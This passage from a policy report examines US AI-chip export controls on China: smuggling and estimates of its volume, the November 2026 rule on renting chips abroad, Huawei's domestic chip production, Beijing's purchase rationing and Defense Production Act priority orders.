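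The controls may have given Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies could not. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to accept Huawei's worse chips and unfamiliar software. If those customers help Huawei improve its products over several years, the controls will have given the US a large lead now but a stronger competitor later. Nobody can yet measure that effect, and how much it matters depends on how important the next few years of AI development turn out to be. Someone who expects decisive advances soon will worry less about a stronger Huawei in the 2030s than someone who expects slow progress.

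All of these estimates depend on knowing where the chips are. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), computer engineer Samar Ansari argues that the controls depend on officials being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, notice when a third country passes them on, and prevent Chinese companies from renting the same computing power through the cloud, but that the controls don't provide these abilities. A licence application describes a sale, and BIS has no automatic way to learn what happens to the chip afterwards.

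## Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the rules against them

Chinese developers can get around the licence requirement by buying chips smuggled into China in breach of US law, or by renting chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and using them remotely, so that no chip enters China. Renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule to restrict it. The rule also affects American developers, because sellers of AI chips must now ask every foreign data centre who its customers are.

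### How chips reach China

A smuggler needs an intermediary that looks like an ordinary customer. The largest US case so far concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors have charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 80,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They allege that the employees had a front company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order far more servers than it could store or use. Brokers working with the employees then allegedly sent most of the servers to China. Prosecutors value the servers that arrived there in April and May 2025 alone at $510 million. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public.

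Smugglers also have to get past inspections by chip sellers and officials, who sometimes visit buyers to check that the servers are there. In one case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. In 2025 testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only compares labels with a delivery list would miss both tricks.

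Once the chips are in China, resellers can trade them openly, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips covered by American export controls. Buyers pay a premium. In one deal, a broker sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, roughly twice what the manufacturer charged. The Financial Times found that resellers sold more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when Nvidia needed a licence to sell even its weaker H20 to China.

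Few of these accounts have been tested in court. The Hao Global case has gone further, with a plea deal that covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 2% of the number alleged in the Supermicro case.

### Estimates of the volume

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and slightly more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the time. The estimate averages two calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

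The first calculation starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces that total because some reports may be wrong and some chips may not have arrived, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. A simplified version shows how much the result depends on that allowance. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of those missing from the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and all the rest, then subtracting a fifth for false reports, gives about 150,000 H100e before the allowance is added.

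| Share of smuggling that became known | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full version gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The uncertainty comes mostly from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Its central guess of 25% draws on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators find between a quarter and a third of cases.

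The second calculation multiplies the estimated number of Chinese resellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by their estimated yearly sales (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

The reseller numbers and the sales per reseller come from earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. It estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The three estimates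 are therefore not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Customs records provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that pass through a port without entering the country. But a sixfold difference is large, and these figures cover only one route.

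### Megaspeed and slow enforcement

Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers in Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The authorities suspect that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 are. Some could be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

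Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners who may have ties to China. The company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Such a business has an innocent reason to buy many chips and have Chinese clients, which makes diversion harder to spot.

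In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments disclosed that Commerce had demanded records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 and reviewed the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. More than a year later, Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of holding back tougher export controls. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

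BIS can list a company without a criminal conviction, and each month of delay leaves the company free to order more chips. There can be good reasons to wait, since a listing warns a suspect that investigators are interested. But BIS held shipments in the Supermicro case well before prosecutors filed charges, which suggests that it can act sooner when it wants to.

### Renting chips outside China

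Renting chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home, according to Fortune (2025). Their company had done this before through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reported that after Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian host asked the company to register a company in Malaysia instead.

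Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because BIS controlled goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules. The 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" based in China did not explicitly cover a Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

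The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A quarter of the institute's forecast of 1.7 million H100e for all of China would be about 425,000, more than the 300,000 at Colossus 1. These are forecasts, and no public record lists who rents which chips. The institute's quarter can't be added to Epoch AI's third for smuggled chips, because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented ones.

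Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they are not allowed to import. If he is right, the chips could have been smuggled or rented abroad, and only smuggling would clearly have broken the rules.

### Earlier attempts to control renting

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting chips, but customers would not have needed a licence to rent them. The administration left office without finalizing the proposal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a scheme like this even if it never blocks a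 customer, because otherwise it cannot know how Chinese companies get around the controls.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. BIS had supported the bill, but it has not become law.

BIS then restricted renting without it, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The authorship matters for enforcement because BIS has to apply a policy that its own department had reportedly resisted.

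### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule contains two new licence requirements and a new reading of an old one.

| Control | When a licence is needed | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | AI chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | November 2026 |
| Data-centre use | A foreign data centre gives companies based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP | November 2026 |
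| "For an entity" | A company from a restricted country buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's compute | November 2023, according to BIS |

The first control aims to stop smuggling through countries where BIS sees a high risk of it. BIS reviews each application on its merits and considers how well the country controls its own exports. American companies are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report on the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

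The second control also applies to American companies, and it covers data centres in every foreign country, including close allies. For example, Microsoft's suppliers would need a licence to supply it in Malaysia if they knew that it rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies there. The control excludes systems that only recommend products or posts to users, provided the supplier reports them to BIS.

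The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. Meta used 21 times the threshold for Llama 3 405B. A developer restricted to 757 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek's run, but it would take almost three times as long. The AI diffusion rule would have let a customer import more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

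BIS expects a chip seller to obtain a foreign data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. A seller that ships without resolving the doubt therefore risks a violation even if it has no evidence of a Chinese customer.

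The checks also cover the customers' customers. BIS counts compute that a data centre sells to a non-Chinese company if that company trains models for a Chinese one or provides models to it. Read literally, this could include an American developer that rents chips in Europe and sells access to its models to a Chinese-owned business. The developer's host would then have to ask about the developer's clients. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects hosts to rewrite their contracts to get this information (*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

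### How a lawful tenant loses its chips

Suppose a Chinese company has rented 2,000 H100s in a large Malaysian data centre since 2025, using less than half of the site. The arrangement was lawful under BIS's earlier advice. Under the new rule, the company's use of about 32 million TPP means that the data centre must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, and applying by then is not enough. Without a licence, the data centre must end the service or "face future export restrictions". If it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, it will probably end the service.

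The tenant cannot apply in the host's place, since the host is responsible for the chips. It could offer to give up 1,243 of them to stay under the limit, but that might not be enough if the host has other Chinese customers, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether BIS counts separate customers' chips together. The tenant is unlikely to recover its losses from the host, because hosting contracts commonly exclude liability for government orders. Ninety days is also the notice that SpaceX must eventually give Anthropic, but those two companies can negotiate an extension.

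New rentals get no such grace period, so a host needs a licence before it signs a Chinese customer above the threshold. BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same racks and the host had no part in importing them.

BIS now maintains that chips for a data centre have needed a licence since 2023 if one tenant uses more than half of the site, and it has asked companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres significant but contestable. Companies could reasonably point to the advice that computing services were outside the rules.

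BIS's legal power is in doubt for a similar reason. Its support for a new law is hard to explain if it could already control remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether Congress has authorised every part of the rule. BIS has a stronger case for refusing to let new chips leave for a data centre with too many Chinese customers, since it has always licensed exports according to their use. Its case is weaker for chips already abroad, where only the computing power moves. Chinese tenants cannot count on a court to settle this before February.

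### What can still get through

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Their chips have not left the country, so they need no export licence, and a Chinese company could still rent them if an American host agreed. The 2024 proposal would have required those hosts to identify such customers, but it never took effect. The United States therefore now asks foreign data centres for information that it does not require in the same way from American ones.

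A Chinese company can also spread its rentals across many data centres. It could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000, without exceeding any limit that BIS has clearly stated, as long as it used less than half of each site and there were few other Chinese customers there. It could use these chips to serve users and run small experiments, but it could not train one large model on all of them without linking the sites, which BIS would then count as one. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than other uses, which fits its stated purpose.

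A Chinese company can no longer get around the rules by registering a subsidiary in Malaysia, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent company. Hidden ownership is harder to stop. A tenant that is locally owned on paper but has a Chinese company behind it could still pass a host's checks, especially if the host wants the rent. Recommendation systems are another loophole, because social media companies can rent chips for them without a licence. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the companies were also using the chips to train a chatbot.

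BIS relies mostly on the threat of restricting a host's future chip supply. This deters hosts that plan to grow more than those that have already bought all the chips they want. Smugglers may also pay hosts more for their older chips, because some Chinese companies that lose rented capacity will turn to the black market. To close these gaps, BIS would need to track where chips are and how they are used, but the rule relies on paperwork.

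### How China and the host countries replied

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in its trade with other countries. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, promised measures to defend China's interests but did not name any. The timing was delicate because Trump was due in China that week for a summit with President Xi Jinping.

Malaysia had been under American pressure since at least March 2025, when its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). On 12 November 2026, days before the rule came out, Malaysia announced it was considering a law to oversee data centres and advanced chips, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote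 Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the American rule to reduce demand at both existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia hit hardest. Malaysia has reason to cooperate because BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. BIS also considers a government's cooperation when it reviews licences for the five countries, so Malaysia's new disclosure requirements could help local hosts get chips.

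## Chinese-made chips as a substitute for imports

A Chinese developer that can't import or rent Nvidia's best chips can buy Chinese ones, mostly from Huawei. The US government doesn't have to approve the sale of a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells in China. But Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and much of that will still depend on foreign memory.

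### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is equivalent to about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100. Its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, is equivalent to only about half an H100, because Huawei made the processor dies smaller to get more working ones from each wafer.

Huawei's 950 chip comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory, which is good enough for reading a user's prompt. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is meant for writing replies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and estimates where the memory for each type comes from.

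| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia should ship about 23 million. Based on smuggling estimates that Epoch AI acknowledges are speculative, more than 40% of Huawei's computing power would come from chips with foreign memory.

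Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips even in China, and in September it put off selling them abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That month the price of its 950DT card passed 250,000 yuan ($37,000), up 20% to 50% in two months (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*). Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, does more than six times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the 950DT at that price.

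Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300. In October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. Huawei's 950DT does half as much computing as an H200 for a third of that price, but its price excludes the rest of the server, so the comparison favors Huawei.

### Making the processors without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the only one in the country that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors. It has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several exposures. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC's newest process, N+3, is so expensive that it probably needs subsidies. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

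If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get bigger:

Yield of a large die = (yield of a small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. By the same formula, a 910C die of about 665 square millimetres would yield 18%, and a 950 die of about 400 would yield 35%. The 950 would therefore give about twice as much working silicon per wafer as the 910C. Actual yields may be lower. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, miss their targets.

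In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged the N+3 process unsuitable for data-centre chips because of its low yields. Huawei has been mass-producing the 950PR on N+3 since about then, so the process works, but Huawei's customers or the state must bear the cost.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis calculated that it would have 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put all of China below 20,000 in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Even at the lower figure, wafer supply does not seem to limit Huawei in 2026. About 140 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer. If only a fifth work, a wafer yields 28 dies, enough for 14 chips, and the year's 1.07 million 950s need about 6,400 wafers a month. Phone processors and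 other designers' chips compete for the rest.

### Memory is the tightest limit

Chinese companies built up about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

The main Chinese supplier is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that is stacked to make HBM. CXMT is well funded and is building more plants, but stacking the dies and connecting them vertically is a separate skill. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that CXMT's version was reportedly in an early trial run. Epoch AI is somewhat more optimistic, crediting CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, with enough HBM for 240,000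 chips this year. Huawei does not reveal who makes the HBM it designs, so outsiders cannot confirm either account.

At 96 gigabytes each, 240,000 chips need 23 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about 1% of what the world produced in 2025.

Huawei is also developing HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the newest Korean type, and will present it in February 2027, according to *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The design bonds whole wafers together with copper connections, which requires very precise alignment, and Huawei has not yet shown that it can make the memory in quantity.

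### Joining many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, mostly through optical fibre, so that they can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, links 72 chips in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 290 H100e | About 180 H100e |
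| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Total memory speed | About 1,200 terabytes a second | About 580 terabytes a second |
| Electricity | About 580 kilowatts | About 150 kilowatts |
| H100e per kilowatt | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Huawei's system has 60% more computing power than Nvidia's but uses almost four times as much electricity. The electricity figure comes from dividing the power of Huawei's Horinger data centre, 170 megawatts, by its 113,000 chips, which gives about 1,500 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers' power. The result agrees with a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited in Xataka's Spanish article *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.

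Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. It fills about 160 cabinets and is rated at 8 exaflops (8 billion billion 8-bit operations a second), according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. That is about the rated speed of 4,000 H100s, or 22 of Nvidia's racks.

In an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this across 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data crossing the system passes through shared links that may be congested. Programmers must keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, which is easier for some models than for others. Huawei has not published measurements of the distant links' speed.

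### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power its computers could draw. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, then calculated how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts. The site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) are roughly the right size for that load.

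Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the three buildings in operation contain about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of an older model, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That gives Horinger about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus II in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or about 12% at the top of the range.

Horinger has five times the computing power that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028, though American sites are growing faster. Epoch AI found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. China has abundant electricity and can put up buildings, so the shortage of chips keeps its sites small.

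### What runs on Chinese chips

The best evidence that Ascend chips can do demanding work comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026, it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT and said these chips were handling large-scale user traffic. According to 张, prompts averaged 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the reply to begin, then received 138 tokens a second. Each card brought in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

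TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares these results with Nvidia's Blackwell. A 950DT writes replies at about 30% of a Blackwell chip's rate and reads prompts at a third of its rate. It has only about a fifth of Blackwell's computing power, but half its memory speed. DeepSeek also greatly improved its software and designed the model so that 64 cards could share the work, and each card now writes 2.75 times as fast as before. DeepSeek measured the speeds itself, on a model built to suit the chip, so another developer's model may run much worse.

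The same DeepSeek software also still supports an Nvidia chip, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. One reason is that Nvidia has developed its programming tools, CUDA, with the leading AI companies for years, while Chinese equivalents tend to be unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI. Another is that training, like reading prompts, depends mainly on raw computing power, where Ascend chips are weakest.

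Some Chinese companies train on Chinese chips. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers* reported that in 2025 Alibaba was using its own chips for smaller models and Baidu was experimenting with its own for new versions of Ernie. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese chips can already support very large training runs, though perhaps only with a lot of time and engineering work.

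### How Beijing steers buyers

Chinese companies would buy far more from Nvidia if the US and Chinese governments let them, and Beijing uses this demand to build up Huawei and its domestic rivals. In September 2025, a month after steering buyers away from Nvidia's H20 chip, Beijing ordered Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to cancel purchases of another Nvidia chip made for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. The Chinese government also wants Chinese companies to get 70% of their silicon wafers from domestic suppliers in 2026.

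Beijing has rationed Nvidia's H200 instead of banning it. In July 2026 officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy some, stating how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for serving users. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

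The first deliveries came in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

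Nvidia's reported sales do not account for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That would be only $4,000 per chip for a stockpile that size, and even the much weaker H20 cost at least $10,000. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips at other times, or the sources may have exaggerated the stockpile.

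If the figure is right, and each chip in Hong Kong counts as one H100e, Beijing is holding back computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's total 2026 output. This industrial policy is preventing Chinese developers from training some models for now.

The policy is changing what companies buy. In a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, firms planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products over the next year, up from 30% (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

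Yet the same three companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules still allow, mainly to serve users, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia has warned that it may deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers requested. These orders suggest that Chinese chips are either too scarce or still a second choice, even for serving users, which is what they do best.

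### What self-reliance buys

A developer that uses Ascend chips no longer depends on export decisions by BIS, which has changed its policy on the H20 and the H200 within months. But it gets fewer and less powerful chips. A developer that wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for training would need about 40,000 of Nvidia's B300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, which is more than 60% of the 320,000 that Huawei can make in 2026. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek reportedly plans to build a cluster of about a gigawatt with these chips. If a 950DT draws as much power as a 910C, the cluster would need about 670,000 of them.

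The supply is not yet fully Chinese, because SMIC still relies on foreign lithography machines and Huawei on foreign memory. Huawei plans to make denser chips after 2030 by stacking processor dies on top of each other, and many of the machines for this come from European and Japanese companies. Most of these machines are outside the export controls today, but Washington and its allies could add them.

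Using Chinese chips also replaces some of a developer's foreign risks with domestic ones. The developer relies on a single advanced foundry, which has been raising its prices, and on Huawei's decisions about whom to supply first. Beijing decides how many Nvidia chips the developer may import as a supplement. This trade already looks tolerable for serving users, since DeepSeek's cards earn money and China has electricity to spare. For training the largest models, it means delay, which does more harm the faster American developers move.

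### Forecasts

Epoch AI, which has published the most detailed forecasts, assumes that SMIC cannot get beyond 5-nanometre-class chips before 2030 and that Chinese memory production will grow quickly.

| Year | Main assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Only Chinese HBM; CXMT uses 100,000 wafers a month for it and Huawei gets 65% | About 1 million | About 1% |
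| 2028 | Smugglers bring in ten times as much HBM as well | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | China makes 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling in the second case implausible because it would cost over $40 billion. It also expects the main limit to shift by 2028, as Chinese HBM becomes less scarce and Huawei's weaker processors do less and less computing per gigabyte relative to Nvidia's.

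The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That fits Epoch AI's figures only if the increase starts from the small number of chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. A hundredfold rise from 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026. The council's other forecast is easier to defend. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

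China could supply its own developers without matching Nvidia, so measuring its output as a share of Nvidia's is a harsh test of self-sufficiency. Production of 1 million H100e a year in 2028 would still fall well short of demand, since Chinese companies sought 3.4 million American chips in six months of 2025 and 2026. If Huawei made 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, that year's output would be at least twice what the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Chinese developers could then train models far larger than today's without imports, but they would probably still be behind American rivals with several times as much computing power.

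## How governments can redirect compute at home

The Chinese government limits how many Nvidia chips Chinese developers may import. The US government can legally order a chip supplier or cloud host to serve a government project first, even if another customer has already booked the capacity. It can also make sellers put American buyers ahead of foreign ones, and it can blacklist a developer, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in March 2026.

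### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to fill orders for national defence ahead of other orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses chip exports, runs this priority system. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), call the prioritised orders "rated orders". In 2024 BIS changed only the wording of the parts on accepting and scheduling rated orders, according to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

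If the Pentagon wants 30,000 H100s for six months from an American cloud host that has rented out all its chips, it can place an order rated DO or DX. The order must support an approved programme, such as a military, energy or homeland security project, and must name a delivery date. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders too.

The host has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. After a disaster, the order can require an answer within six hours. The host may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms or if it doesn't sell that service. If it cannot meet the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It cannot refuse just because ordinary customers have already booked the chips, and it cannot charge the government more than it charges them.

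If the host cannot meet the required date without disrupting other customers, it has to delay those with unrated orders. The rules do not specify which ones, so the host can presumably choose. Amazon and Google might then have to decide whether to delay a rival AI developer or their other tenants.

The host must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for anything it needs to do the job, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. In the regulation's example, a company with a rated order for a navigation system uses the same rating to buy the semiconductors for it.

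The displaced developer cannot recover its losses from the host. Under the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Courts have read this protection broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, when military orders came first, and a jury awarded it about $25 million. A federal appeals court set the award aside in 1976, holding that the Act could protect the manufacturer even where officials had asked for priority informally.

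In the example, the developer loses 30,000 chips for six months, or 180,000 H100e-months. That is a twentieth of the 3.6 million that Anthropic could lose if SpaceX took back Colossus 1 and replacements took 15 months. But the developer might get only about three weeks' warning, compared with 90 days from SpaceX.

### Which chips and clouds it could reach

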